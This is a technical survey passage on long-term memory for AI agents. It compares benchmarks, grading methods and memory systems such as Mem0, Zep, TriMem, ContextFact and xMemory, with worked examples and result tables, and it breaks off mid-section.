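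In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) argue that a history stitched together from unrelated conversations is too easy a test, because the topic changes abruptly at every join and a system can tell the pieces apart without much reasoning. Luo, Xu and Yang found that similar but distant passages in LongMemEval-S rarely belong to the same thread, which supports this objection.

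Their own test, BEAM, starts from a plan for each conversation that contains a user profile, a timeline and a storyline. Language models write both sides of the conversation from the plan. The longest conversations use ten linked plans in sequence. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. These include the abilities that LongMemEval covers, as well as putting events in order, noticing contradictions and following an instruction that the user gave long ago, such as the forgotten rule about the production database in Du's example. Human reviewers chose the questions and split each ideal answer into separate criteria. A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, and the score is the average. An answer that meets two criteria, half meets a third and misses a fourth gets 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

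MemoryAgentBench mostly uses long texts instead of chats and gives them to the agent piece by piece. Its questions test four abilities: finding a particular passage, learning a task from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and handling facts that later text replaces.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can act on what it remembers, using chains of subtasks in which the later ones cannot be solved without information from the earlier ones. There are 270 group trips, 221 web searches, 150 shopping tasks and 60 chains of proofs from mathematics and physics papers. In a typical trip, one traveller starts with a fixed itinerary, and the agent plans for others who join one at a time. One says, "I want to have dinner with Rebecca on the second day," and another wants a hotel rated at least two levels above Rebecca's, so the agent needs Rebecca's bookings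 from an earlier session. Only one plan satisfies everybody, so a program can check the result.

This kind of test is closer to the Northgate renewal than a quiz about a conversation is, and He, Wang and colleagues report that agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo do poorly on it. The results are also harder to interpret, because an agent may fail a proof either because it forgot a lemma or because it is bad at proofs. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the trips with Qwen3-8B, a small model, every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with credit for partly satisfied requests. Those scores are too low to distinguish good memory from bad.

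### Word overlap

The older way to grade a short answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and the score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "18 days" and the model answers "The total duration was 18 days." Two of its six words match, so P = 1/3, R = 1 and F1 = 0.5 for a completely correct answer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, collected cases like this and set them beside the verdict of a language model:

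| Reference | Answer | F1 | Language model's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 days | The total duration was 18 days. | 0.50 | 1 |
| 14:00 | 2 PM | 0.00 | 1 |
| compatible with Mac | not compatible with Mac | 0.86 | 0 |
| three items | five items | 0.50 | 0 |

Word-overlap metrics such as F1 particularly penalize constructed memory, because a model that has rewritten the history tends to answer in its own words. Jiang and colleagues tested six memory systems on LoCoMo. A-MEM, which stores memory as linked notes, got an F1 of 0.116, against 0.268 for SimpleMem. The language model judge scored A-MEM much higher than SimpleMem, at 0.480 against 0.294. Across all six systems, though, the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent pairs.

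### LLM judges

Most recent papers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that takes the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and labels the system's answer right or wrong. These judges usually agree with people. Wu and colleagues measured more than 97% agreement between GPT-4o and human experts on LongMemEval.

The instructions in the judge's prompt matter, however. Jiang and colleagues graded the same six systems with three prompts, each from the paper or code of a different memory system. The two best systems were MAGMA, which stores memories in several linked graphs, and Nemori, which divides a history into episodes:

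| Source of the judge's prompt | Score of MAGMA | Score of Nemori |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGMA | 0.670 | 0.602 |
| Nemori | 0.741 | 0.781 |
| SimpleMem | 0.665 | 0.649 |

Nemori's score moves by 0.18 when only the grading prompt changes. MAGMA and Nemori each rank first under their own prompt. Jiang and colleagues, three of whom also built MAGMA, conclude that rankings are stable. The lower four places are the same under all three prompts, but the top two are not, and any claim to beat the best existing system depends on those two.

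The judge prompts differ in leniency. Nemori's instructs the judge to be generous, while SimpleMem's allows dates that are off by one or two days. Under SimpleMem's rule, a system that ignored the wording of Caroline's message and gave the date of the session, 8 May, would pass. Uses that depend on exact dates, such as tracking delivery deadlines, would need a stricter judge.

*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) tests an LLM judge with a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the benchmark's 1,540 questions. GPT-4o mini, with a prompt from published evaluations, accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted most of the vague answers. This result is compatible with 97% agreement between the judge and people on ordinary answers. If 4% of a system's answers are vague and wrong, and the judge accepts 63% of those but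 makes no other mistakes, it still agrees with people 97.5% of the time. A system with poor retrieval probably gives far more vague answers, so a lenient judge inflates the scores of the worst systems most.

The audit also found 99 wrong entries in LoCoMo's answer key. One names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation and image caption mention only a red sports car. Another 24 attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. If the judge applied the key strictly, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%.

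### Why scores from different papers do not compare

Papers differ in other settings besides the judge. In *Memory Tax* (October 2026), He, Zhoubian and colleagues ran 11 memory systems under shared conditions and checked how much their adjustments changed the scores. All figures below are for LongMemEval-S, and the last three rows use Qwen3.6-27B as the answering model.

| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
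| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering model for raw-history retrieval: Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.6-27B | 72.2% | 81.4% |
| Units returned by HippoRAG2, a graph memory: 5 to 10 | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| Messages stored by LightMem: the user's only, to both sides | 70.6% | 78.8% |
| Reranking in MemOS: off to on | 45.6% | 76.6% |

Two papers could thus report results for MemOS on the same 500 questions that differ by 31 points. Many papers claim improvements smaller than any of these changes. Scores also vary through sampling error, with a standard error of about 1.9 points for a system that answers 75% of 500 questions correctly.

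Excluding questions has a similar effect. A system that correctly answers 80% of LoCoMo's 1,540 usual questions and 50% of its 446 adversarial ones would score 80% in a paper that drops the adversarial questions and 73% in a paper that keeps them.

Even the scoring formula may differ between papers. For BEAM's questions about the order of events, *SelfMem* (2026) scores only how well the answer's order matches the correct one. Zhou and colleagues multiply that score by a second number for how many of the right events the answer contains. If an answer names two of four events in the right order, and both methods compare only the named events, it gets 1 in *SelfMem* and 0.67 under Zhou and colleagues' method. The two papers also use different judges, and Zhou and colleagues had to repair the published judge prompt, which did not include the question.

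The amount of retrieved text is the hardest setting to equalise. Since a fixed k favours systems with large memory units, He, Zhoubian and colleagues define a retrieval scope:

RS = tokens in the units that the model reads / tokens in all units in the store

They chose k for nearly every system so that its scope was at least that of raw-history retrieval. This is fairer than using the same k for every system, but the same share of two stores can contain different numbers of tokens. Two per cent of a 115,000-token history is 2,300 tokens, while two per cent of a store condensed to 20,000 tokens is 400. They acknowledge that the measure does not equalise token counts.

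Careful researchers rerun every system under one set-up or decline to compare the scores, as *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) does with scores from a different model and protocol. Many published tables compare scores from different set-ups anyway. The audit by penfieldlabs lists public reports from researchers who could not reproduce published results, including a disputed score for Zep and a complaint about Mem0, two companies that sell agent memory.

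### How much room the tests leave

Suppose everyone did use the same settings. A test could still say little about memory if a system can do well without one. Jiang and colleagues call this saturation. All ten LoCoMo conversations together come to about 166,000 tokens, so a model with a million-token window could read the entire test at once, and a LongMemEval-S history would fit eight times over. LongMemEval-M, a version of the same test with about 1.5 million tokens per question, does not fit, and neither do BEAM's longest conversations. Jiang and colleagues propose that papers report the difference between a memory system and the full-context baseline:

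Δ = score with memory − score with full context

The saturation ratings are based on the size and structure of each test, not on measurements, and text that fits in the window can still be hard to use. A memory with a small Δ can still be useful because it may be cheaper to run.

He, Zhoubian and colleagues measured the room for improvement on 15 tests by trying very simple methods, with Qwen3.6-27B as the answering model. The simplest method picks the two rarest words in the question, prefers chunks that contain both, then chunks that contain either, and breaks ties at random. It scored above 50% on six of the tests. Hybrid search with reranking scored above 70% on six.

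| Test | Two rarest words | Hybrid search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| MemoryAgentBench | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| LongMemEval-S | 46.2% | 77.6% |
| LongMemEval-M | 41.2% | 64.4% |
| MINT-Eval | 20.4% | 28.6% |

MINT-Eval, at the bottom, contains histories in which many similar facts change and interfere with one another, as when customers revise their terms.

The practical ceiling on a memory benchmark is usually below 100%. Oracle retrieval estimates it by giving the model exactly the messages that contain the evidence, so any remaining errors come from reading and not from search. With oracle retrieval, Qwen3.6-27B answers 84.6% of LongMemEval-S correctly. With no history it gets 9.0%, partly because declining to answer is sometimes right. Hybrid search scores 77.6%, seven points below oracle retrieval, and a constructed memory can gain more than that only if it presents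 the evidence more clearly than the original messages do. On PersonaMem-v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about preferences that a user has implied, the gap between hybrid search and oracle retrieval is 26 points (46.8% against 72.9%), so an elaborate memory has a much better chance of improving the score there.

Readers of most memory papers cannot make this calculation because the papers leave out the simple baseline of retrieving from the raw history. He, Zhoubian and colleagues checked the papers behind the systems they tested and several other influential ones. Setting aside HippoRAG2, which began as a retrieval system, they found results for this baseline only in the papers on LightMem, PlugMem and Mem-T.

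## What is gained and lost by storing extracted facts?

The simplest constructed memory is a list of short facts that a model has picked out of the history. Mem0, made by the company of the same name, is the usual example, and many later papers use it as a baseline.

### One message through Mem0

In an invented example, Dana Ruiz of Northgate Dental writes to the sterilizer company's agent on 9 February: "$48,000 still works for us. We'll take 10% off instead of 15% for paying in advance, but only this year, because we have money left until the new budget starts in April. Please email me the contract."

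*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of writing to memory. In the first, a language model reads the new message and the one before it. For context, it also gets the ten messages before those and a summary of the whole conversation, which a background process refreshes periodically. The model then lists the facts worth keeping from the new pair of messages.

In the second phase, the program takes each candidate fact and fetches the ten stored memories whose embeddings are most similar to it. The model compares them with the candidate and calls one of four functions. ADD stores the candidate as a new memory. UPDATE replaces a stored memory with a fuller version. DELETE removes a stored memory that the candidate contradicts, and NOOP ("no operation") leaves the store as it is. Dana's message might go through like this:

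| Candidate fact | Closest stored memory | Operation | Store afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northgate pays $48,000 a year | Northgate pays $48,000 a year | NOOP | Northgate pays $48,000 a year |
| Northgate gets 10% off for paying in advance | Northgate gets 15% off for paying in advance | DELETE, then ADD | Northgate gets 10% off for paying in advance |
| Dana Ruiz wants the contract by email | Dana Ruiz signs for Northgate | UPDATE | Dana Ruiz signs for Northgate and wants the contract by email |
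| Northgate's budget year starts in April | None | ADD | Northgate's budget year starts in April |

The second row departs from the published pseudocode, which gives each candidate exactly one operation. Followed literally, the pseudocode would delete the 15% memory without storing the 10% one, so a working version needs to do both. Deletion also erases the fact that the company once offered 15%, which matters if someone later asks how the price was reached.

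Every sentence in the last column is true, and a search for Northgate's discount would find the right one. But the words "only this year" are gone, and the reason for the deal is now a separate fact about budgets, with no link to the discount. An agent drafting next year's renewal would assume that Northgate is happy with 10%. A better prompt might have kept the qualifier, but whoever writes the prompt has to guess which details someone will need later.

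### Linked notes in A-MEM

*Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces A-MEM's linked notes to the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping index cards that refer to one another. For each interaction, the model writes a note with keywords, tags and a description of the context. The program then finds existing notes with similar embeddings, and the model decides which to link to the new one. The model may also rewrite the descriptions of those notes in light of the new one, a step called memory evolution.

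Dana's message would become one note, probably linked to the January note about the price. The model might then add to the January note that a discount now applies. This keeps more of the connections than Mem0 does, but a bad write can also damage older notes.

### Cheap to read, expensive to build

An extracted fact is a good target for search because it names the customer instead of using "we", and its embedding represents a single subject. Sun and colleagues compared searching facts with searching five-turn chunks of LoCoMo, returning five results each time. The facts led to needed messages more often. For example, a question containing the word "career" brought back many irrelevant chunks that mentioned a job or a career. Like many retrieval tests, though, this one counted a search as successful if it found any one needed message, even if it missed others.

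Facts also take up little room in the prompt. In the Mem0 company's own evaluation on LoCoMo, with GPT-4o mini:

| Method | Tokens from the history or memory | Median response time | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | 26,031 | 9.9 s | 72.9% |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 0.7 s | 66.9% |
| Raw-history retrieval (best setting) | 512 | 0.8 s | 61.0% |

(Teams count LoCoMo's conversations differently, at anywhere from 16,000 to 26,000 tokens, probably because they format names and timestamps differently.)

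The comparison with raw-history retrieval is weak. Chhikara and colleagues never returned more than two chunks because they said more would cover the whole conversation. That is roughly true of their largest chunks, of 8,192 tokens, but it would take about a hundred of the 256-token chunks that did best. Given how much accuracy Bao and colleagues lost by returning too few chunks, Mem0's six-point lead is over a baseline that retrieved too little.

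*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for storing facts, from a test of Mem0 on LongMemEval-S with Qwen3.5-27B. On questions that combine several sessions, the model answered 78.2% correctly with about 1,200 tokens of memory from Mem0, and 75.2% with the full history of about 104,000 tokens. On questions about time, the scores were 82.7% and 77.4%. The extracted facts did slightly better even though fragmentation hurts most on these kinds of questions. A stronger model might get more out of the full history.

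Storing extracted facts saves tokens when the model answers questions, but extracting and storing them uses many tokens first. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this with GPT-4.1 mini in *RecMem*. To process an average LoCoMo conversation, which they put at 16,000 tokens, Mem0 used 1.52 million tokens and A-MEM 1.46 million, over 90 times the length of the conversation, because the model rereads context and old memories at every step. Each question then takes about 2,100 tokens with Mem0 and 31,500 with full context. Mem0 therefore starts saving tokens only after about 52 questions on the same conversation, more than many support conversations will ever receive.

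### What extraction leaves out

Sun and colleagues measured this loss by counting how many content words from each LoCoMo reference answer appeared anywhere in the dialogue, and how many appeared anywhere in the extracted facts. The facts covered 14.5% less than the dialogue. One missing word was "trans", which the model had dropped as a mere modifier. Matching words is a rough measure, but because the check includes the whole store, it separates what extraction loses from what search fails to find.

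Huang and colleagues removed search in another way, by putting each system's entire store into the prompt and having Qwen3.5-27B answer the LoCoMo questions from that text alone.

| What the model read | Tokens | All questions | Single-fact questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original dialogue | 20,441 | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Mem0's store | 6,774 | 63.4% | 69.8% |
| SimpleMem's store | 10,581 | 78.1% | 79.7% |
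| LightMem's store | 16,771 | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| Memora's store | 39,601 | 84.1% | 90.8% |

On single-fact questions, all seven stores from earlier systems did worse than the dialogue. One of them, Memora, files detailed memories under short index phrases and holds about twice as much text as the dialogue.

Mem0 scored 62.9% with its normal search, which retrieves about 1,300 tokens. Giving the model the whole store raised the score by only half a point, so a better search could hardly have helped. Some of the shortfall may come from how the model reads a long list of disconnected facts, but most of it probably arises when Mem0 writes facts to the store.

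Extraction can systematically omit some kinds of information, such as what the assistant said. LongMemEval-S has 56 questions about the assistant's statements. Huang et al. found that Mem0 answered 14.3% of them correctly, compared with 98.2% for full context. Sun et al. and Dai et al. got about 50% from Mem0 on the same questions, so the result depends on the set-up, but even 50% is poor.

Extraction also introduces mistakes. When Huang and colleagues asked models to convert relative dates to absolute ones during extraction, GPT-4.1 mini took "next month" in a conversation from 14 August 2023 to mean August. Qwen3.5-27B dated "last week", said on 3 August 2023, to 27 August 2022. Using ordinary code to work out the dates before extraction raised accuracy on questions about time by 3.7 points with either model. Leaving dates out is worse. Chhikara and colleagues had ChatGPT's memory feature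 extract facts from LoCoMo and told it to include timestamps, but most of the resulting memories had none. ChatGPT answered 21.7% of the questions about time correctly, compared with 55.5% for Mem0.

Sun and colleagues found that, even when the search had succeeded, the model did considerably worse on questions that needed several pieces of evidence than on those that needed one. They blame shallow reasoning, meaning that the model can repeat a fact but struggles to draw a conclusion from several. That is probably part of the cause, but a search again counted as successful if it found just one needed message. Fragmentation therefore probably contributes too, because the model may not have had all the evidence.

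### Keeping the conversation behind the facts

One remedy is to search the extracted facts but also give the model the original dialogue. TriMem, proposed by Sun and colleagues, stores raw dialogue, facts and profiles. The model reads the dialogue 40 turns at a time and writes facts with fields for time, people and the numbers of the turns they came from. It then combines all the facts about each person into a profile. To answer a question, the program searches only the facts and retrieves up to 25. It uses each fact's turn numbers to find the original dialogue and the person's name to find the profile, then gives the model all three. A search about Northgate's discount would match the short fact about 10%, and its turn number would lead to Dana's message, which includes "only this year".

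With GPT-4.1 mini on LoCoMo, graded by word overlap (F1), TriMem scored 54.3 using about 1,200 tokens per question. SimpleMem scored 50.3 with about 600 tokens, A-MEM 39.1 with 1,300 and Mem0 35.8 with 1,150. On LongMemEval-S, graded by an LLM judge, TriMem answered 82.8% correctly, against 75.8% for SimpleMem and 56.4% for Mem0. (These figures count every question equally. The published averages for the other systems give equal weight to six question types, which makes them slightly higher.)

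These leads are hard to trust fully. Sun and colleagues improved TriMem's prompts over four rounds, using Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse its failures on two of LoCoMo's ten conversations, but kept the other systems' original settings. TriMem led on the other eight conversations too, which is reassuring. A bigger worry is that their full-context baseline scored far lower than in other studies using the same model. Its F1 was 17.9, compared with 57.3 in Huang and colleagues' test on the same question types, and it scored 35.4% on LongMemEval-S, compared with 66.2% in Dai and colleagues' test. Longer answers could explain much of the F1 gap, but probably not the gap on LongMemEval-S, where an LLM judge scored the answers.

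Comparisons of TriMem with cut-down versions of itself avoid this problem:

| Answering model | Full TriMem (F1) | Without profiles | Without raw dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.3 | 51.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 47.5 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.0 | 52.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 45.2 | 44.1 |

In TriMem, the original text improved scores more than the profiles did with every model tested. Profiles helped most on questions that also need general knowledge, where they raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 34.3 to 43.9. TriMem writes profiles only for people, so a company would need to extend them to customers and contracts.

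### Larger facts, tied to entities

Another remedy is to divide the conversation in better places. In ContextFact, Huang and colleagues' system, each memory centres on one main fact and includes whatever is needed to understand it, such as reasons, conditions and outcomes, even when these come from different parts of the session. ContextFact would record from Dana's message that Northgate accepts 10% instead of 15% for paying in advance, this year only, because it has money left before the April budget.

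To test whether the extra context was worth its length, they split their finished memories into single sentences and, separately, into minimal "atomic" facts. Qwen3.5-27B then answered LoCoMo questions using the same number of tokens of each type, retrieved by hybrid search. With 2,000 tokens, it answered 82.9% of questions correctly from complete memories, 80.5% from sentences and 78.8% from atomic facts. For questions that combine several facts, the result depended on the token budget. With 500 tokens, atomic facts did better (66.0% against 56.0% for complete memories), since about 20 of them fit where only four complete memories did. With 4,000 tokens, complete memories did better (78.4% against 75.2%). Atomic facts are thus a good choice only if the prompt has very little room.

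ContextFact also keeps a record for each entity, such as a person, object, project or event. The model lists the entities in every session and matches them with those from earlier sessions. Later it rereads the source dialogue to merge duplicates and separate entities it had wrongly combined. Each record links to its supporting facts. To answer a question, the program retrieves up to 30 facts and 30 entities, follows the links one step to collect more, and uses a reranker to select the best ten of each.

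Grouping memories into entity records helps with the counting problem. In one LoCoMo conversation, three memories mention Calvin's cars: he buys a red sports car, has a Ferrari serviced, and later buys a Ferrari. A model that counts memories would count three cars. The entity records put the first purchase and the service under one car and the later purchase under another, giving a total of two.

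| Method (Qwen3.5-27B) | LoCoMo | Tokens | LongMemEval-S | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | 81.7% | 20,441 | 83.2% | 103,726 |
| Mem0 | 62.9% | 1,265 | 76.8% | 1,192 |
| Memora | 84.3% | 14,156 | 89.2% | 13,588 |
| ContextFact, facts only | 85.3% | 1,153 | 87.6% | 974 |
| ContextFact, facts and entities | 86.5% | 2,907 | 91.0% | 2,854 |

The facts-only version scores 22 points higher than Mem0 on LoCoMo and uses no more tokens. Facts can evidently hold most of what a conversation contains if the model writes them with enough context. Adding entities raised accuracy on LoCoMo's multi-fact questions from 77.0% to 84.0%.

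Entity records lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 51.0% on questions that require general knowledge. When asked in which country two friends wanted to meet, Qwen3.5-27B answered "Boston". Huang and colleagues attributed seven such failures to the model looking up a detail instead of drawing the inference, or focusing on the wrong details. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all seven questions correctly from the same text.

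The model that answers questions matters much more than the model that writes the memories. Opus 5.5 scored 93.6% on LoCoMo using memories written by Qwen3.5-27B and 94.0% using its own, so a company can save money by having a small model build the store. A perfect system would score about the same under strict grading, because LoCoMo's answer key contains errors, which penfieldlabs found.

### Extracting only what recurs

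RecMem, by Dai and colleagues, aims to reduce the computation needed to build the store. It first saves every exchange as it happened, with an embedding, as raw-history retrieval does. When a new exchange arrives, the program looks for similar ones. The model writes a chronological summary of the group only if the program finds at least five with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. The model then rereads the original exchanges and stores the facts that the summary left out. A later exchange that is close enough to an existing summary goes straight into it. For LongMemEval-S, the thresholds were four exchanges and 0.6.

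| Method (GPT-4.1 mini) | LoCoMo | Tokens to build | LongMemEval-S | Tokens to build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | 84.2% | 0 | 66.2% | 0 |
| Raw-history retrieval | 54.4% | 0 | 67.0% | 0 |
| Mem0 | 62.9% | 1,521,000 | 71.2% | 1,627,000 |
| A-MEM | 68.8% | 1,460,000 | 71.6% | 1,264,000 |
| RecMem | 81.1% | 193,000 | 76.8% | 365,000 |

RecMem used 71% to 87% fewer tokens to build its memory than Mem0 and A-MEM, and was more accurate than both. By the same calculation as before, it would use fewer total tokens than full context on LoCoMo after seven questions instead of 52. Its lead over raw-history retrieval is less certain, because Huang and colleagues got 63.9% from that method with the same model.

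RecMem's accuracy depends most on the raw exchanges, which it stores without extraction. When Dai and colleagues removed them, the LoCoMo score fell from 81.1% to 51.9%. Removing only the extracted facts lowered it to 70.6%, and removing only the summaries lowered it to 79.9%. The first drop is unsurprising, since the raw exchanges are the only record of anything that came up only a few times.

Frequency is also a poor guide to importance, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off safety instruction might never trigger extraction. Likewise, if the two sides settle Northgate's free weekend repairs at Elm Street in one exchange on 16 March, RecMem will write no fact about them. It will keep only the raw exchange, which a search can miss.

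## How do graphs and hierarchies link facts scattered over many conversations?

A search for Northgate's contract terms can miss the extracted fact "The Elm Street clinic gets free weekend repairs" because it mentions neither Northgate nor a contract. Some memory systems therefore store connections along with the facts, so that a program that finds one fact can follow its connections to others. Graphs connect facts through the people, companies and things they mention. Hierarchies group facts under broader headings, which the program searches first.

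### From a message to a graph

Zep is a commercial memory service built on an open-source engine called Graphiti. According to Zep, Graphiti builds a knowledge graph and the service runs it at scale. A knowledge graph is a network in which each point is an entity (a person, company or product, for example) and each link is a fact about two entities. Zep's *Context Graph overview* gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", in which Kendra and the shoes are entities and "loves" is the link.

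Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe how a message enters the graph:

1. A language model reads the message together with the four before it and lists the entities. The speaker always counts as one. The model then reviews its list for omissions and inventions.
2. For each entity, the program looks for existing ones with similar names, using embeddings and keywords. The model decides whether any of them is the same thing and, if so, keeps the most complete name. This step, entity resolution, should turn "NDG" and "Northgate" into one customer.
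3. The model writes down the facts. Each joins two different entities and has a short label, such as WORKS_FOR, and a full sentence. The program compares a new fact only with existing links between the same two entities to find duplicates.
4. The model dates each fact.

A fact about three things, such as Dana Ruiz accepting a discount for Northgate, becomes several links. Graphiti also keeps the original message and connects it to everything the model extracted from it, so an agent could trace "10% off" back to Dana's "only this year". The paper's experiments did not test these connections. According to Zep's documentation, the connections identify the source of a fact but don't guarantee that the source or the fact is correct.

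### When a fact held, and when the agent learned it

For each link, Graphiti records the period in which the fact was true and the period in which the store treated it as current. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* calls these by their database terms, valid time and transaction time.

Suppose Paul Okafor signed Northgate's contracts last year. On 26 January, the sterilizer company learns that Dana took over on 1 January.

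| Link | True from | True until | Recorded on | Replaced on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Okafor signs for Northgate | 1 March last year | 1 January | 4 March last year | 26 January |
| Dana Ruiz signs for Northgate | 1 January | (still true) | 26 January | (still current) |

When the new link arrives, a model checks whether it contradicts related links. If it does, the program sets the old link's end date to the new link's start date. Both facts remain, whereas Mem0 would delete the old one. If someone asks who signed for Northgate in mid-January, the answer is Dana. If someone asks why the company addressed its letter of 15 January to Paul, the other timeline shows that the store did not contain the change until 26 January.

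The two timelines differ only if the message includes the date of the change. Graphiti's prompt instructs the model to give a present-tense fact the message's own date and not to infer dates from related events. If Dana had written only "I sign for the clinics now", the graph would show Paul as the signatory until 26 January.

*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time during retrieval. Zep's search does rank facts mainly by text and position in the graph, but it then shows the answering model each fact's dates. Murshed's test with printed years suggests that showing dates resolves most conflicts between old and new versions of a fact, as long as the search returns the new one.

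### Walking from one entity to another

Zep searches the graph in three ways. Cosine similarity and BM25 work as they do on raw chunks, except that they search the sentences attached to the links. Breadth-first search starts from one or more points and collects everything one link away, then two links away, and so on. The starting points can be entities from the latest messages, so the customer's current question doesn't have to name them.

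If a salesperson asks for a draft of the Northgate renewal, the walk might go like this:

| Distance from Northgate Dental | Facts |
| --- | --- |
| One link | Dana Ruiz signs for Northgate; Northgate gets 10% off for paying in advance; the Elm Street clinic belongs to Northgate |
| Two links | The Elm Street clinic gets free weekend repairs |

The walk reaches the repair exception even though it has no word in common with the request.

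A graph walk also reaches many facts that the query doesn't need. If every entity has 20 links, one step from Northgate gives 20 facts and two steps give up to 400. Zep therefore ranks the candidates, for instance by distance from a chosen entity, by how often a conversation mentions them, or with a cross-encoder. In the experiments it kept the 20 most relevant facts and entity summaries. A graph walk can find facts that share no words with the query, but the system still keeps only the top k.

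HippoRAG, another graph memory, replaces the step-by-step walk with Personalized PageRank. This method gives the entities in the question a starting score and spreads it along the links, so items with many short paths to those entities rank high. According to Sheverev and colleagues, the first version was imprecise on simple questions about a single fact, and HippoRAG2 corrected this by integrating the original passages more carefully.

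Rasmussen and colleagues, who all work at Zep, tested their system on LongMemEval-S. With GPT-4o as the answering model, the results were:

| Question type | Full context | Zep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combining several sessions | 44.3% | 57.9% |
| Time | 45.1% | 62.4% |
| Updated facts | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| What the user said in one session | 81.4% | 92.9% |
| What the assistant said in one session | 94.6% | 80.4% |
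| All questions | 60.2% | 71.2% |

Zep gave the model about 1,600 tokens instead of 115,000 and cut the response time from 28.9 seconds to 2.6. The 18.5% gain in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute difference is 11 percentage points. Like Mem0, Zep lost some of what the assistant had said.

The paper does not compare against raw-history retrieval on this test or measure the graph walk separately from the embedding and keyword search, so extraction alone could account for much of the gain. Full context was also a weaker baseline in early 2025. Qwen3.5-27B has since scored 83.2% on the same test by reading the whole history, in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

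### Facts, groups and regrouping in xMemory

Zep's graph also has a top level, which groups entities into communities and holds a summary of each. Zep puts a new entity in the community to which most of its neighbours belong. Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledge that these communities gradually diverge from those a fresh calculation would give, so Zep has to rebuild them from time to time.

xMemory, the hierarchical memory from February 2026, makes such regrouping routine. It has four levels. Messages are at the bottom. Above them are segments, stretches of conversation about one episode. A language model extracts facts from each segment, and the program gathers facts on a common theme into groups.

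A new fact joins the nearest group if its cosine similarity to the group's average embedding exceeds 0.6. Otherwise it starts a group of its own. The program considers splitting a group that has more than 12 facts and merging one that has a single fact. It chooses the change that most improves a score with two parts. One part rewards facts that resemble their own group, and penalises groups that nearly duplicate another group or sit far from all others. The other part rewards even sizes. With N facts in K groups of sizes n₁ to n_K, it is

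N² / (K · Σ nₖ²)

Twelve facts in three groups of four have a score of 144 / (3 × 48) = 1. If the groups have 10, 1 and 1 facts, the score is 144 / (3 × 102) ≈ 0.47.

The limit of 12 comes from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory about how often a choice among n options must go wrong when the evidence is weak. Hu and colleagues assume that a group's summary carries B = 2 bits of information for telling its facts apart, and accept an error rate ε of 15%:

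n ≤ 2^((B + 1) / (1 − ε)) = 2^(3 / 0.85) ≈ 11.5

The 2 bits are a guess. One bit would give a limit of 5, and three bits would give 26. The better argument for 12 is that it scored highest in an experiment with Qwen3-8B on LoCoMo, where limits of 8, 10, 12 and 14 gave word-overlap scores (F1) of 41.2, 42.8, 44.0 and 42.1.

Regrouping matters more than the exact limit. As the memory grew, 45% of existing facts moved to a different group. When Hu and colleagues switched off splitting and merging, F1 fell from 44.0 to 38.6. A customer's history probably needs regrouping too, because a January remark about Saturday repairs may not become a contract term until March.

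The program searches from the top down, picking groups and then facts within them, and gives priority to items that add information missing from the earlier picks. It then adds original segments and messages one at a time, keeping each only if it reduces the answering model's uncertainty, measured from the probabilities the model assigns to the next word of its answer.

One LoCoMo question asks when Gina lost her job at DoorDash. The answer is January 2023, but Gina mentions the job loss again later and then talks at length about the clothing shop she opened. An ordinary search returned a mixture of these passages, and the model gave a vague answer. xMemory stores the job loss and the shop as separate facts in one group and links the job-loss fact to the January conversation.

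| Method (Qwen3-8B, LoCoMo) | F1 | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | 33.5 | 18,536 |
| Raw-history retrieval | 36.5 | 8,633 |
| Nemori | 40.9 | 7,755 |
| xMemory | 44.0 | 4,711 |

Building the memory took about 422,000 tokens on average, so xMemory uses fewer tokens in total than raw-history retrieval only after about 108 questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that simpler retrieval may be better when there are few questions to answer.

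The extraction prompt is poorly suited to contracts because it instructs the model to keep only knowledge that will still be true in six months. In March, a promise to deliver two machines by 15 May fails that test. The message is still stored at the bottom level, but the search can reach it only through another fact from the same segment.

*H-MEM* (Sun, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses a fixed hierarchy of domains, categories, keyword summaries and full episodes. Each entry stores pointers to the entries below it, and the search keeps the best k at every level. With ten domains and a hundred entries under each heading, a flat search compares the question with 10 million episodes, while H-MEM with k = 10 makes about 3,000 comparisons. But if the search picks the right branch with probability 0.95 at each of three levels, it reaches the right episodes only 86% of the time. Sun, Zeng and Zhang argue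 that broad headings are easy to match. That is plausible for one fact about skiing, but a contract is harder because the discount may be stored under finance and the weekend exception under repairs.

### Event trajectories in MemSIF

MemSIF, from August 2026, is designed to follow an event through a long conversation history. It divides the history into segments by topic, then joins segments about the same event into a chain, which Luo and colleagues call an event trajectory.

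Both steps use the same matching formula:

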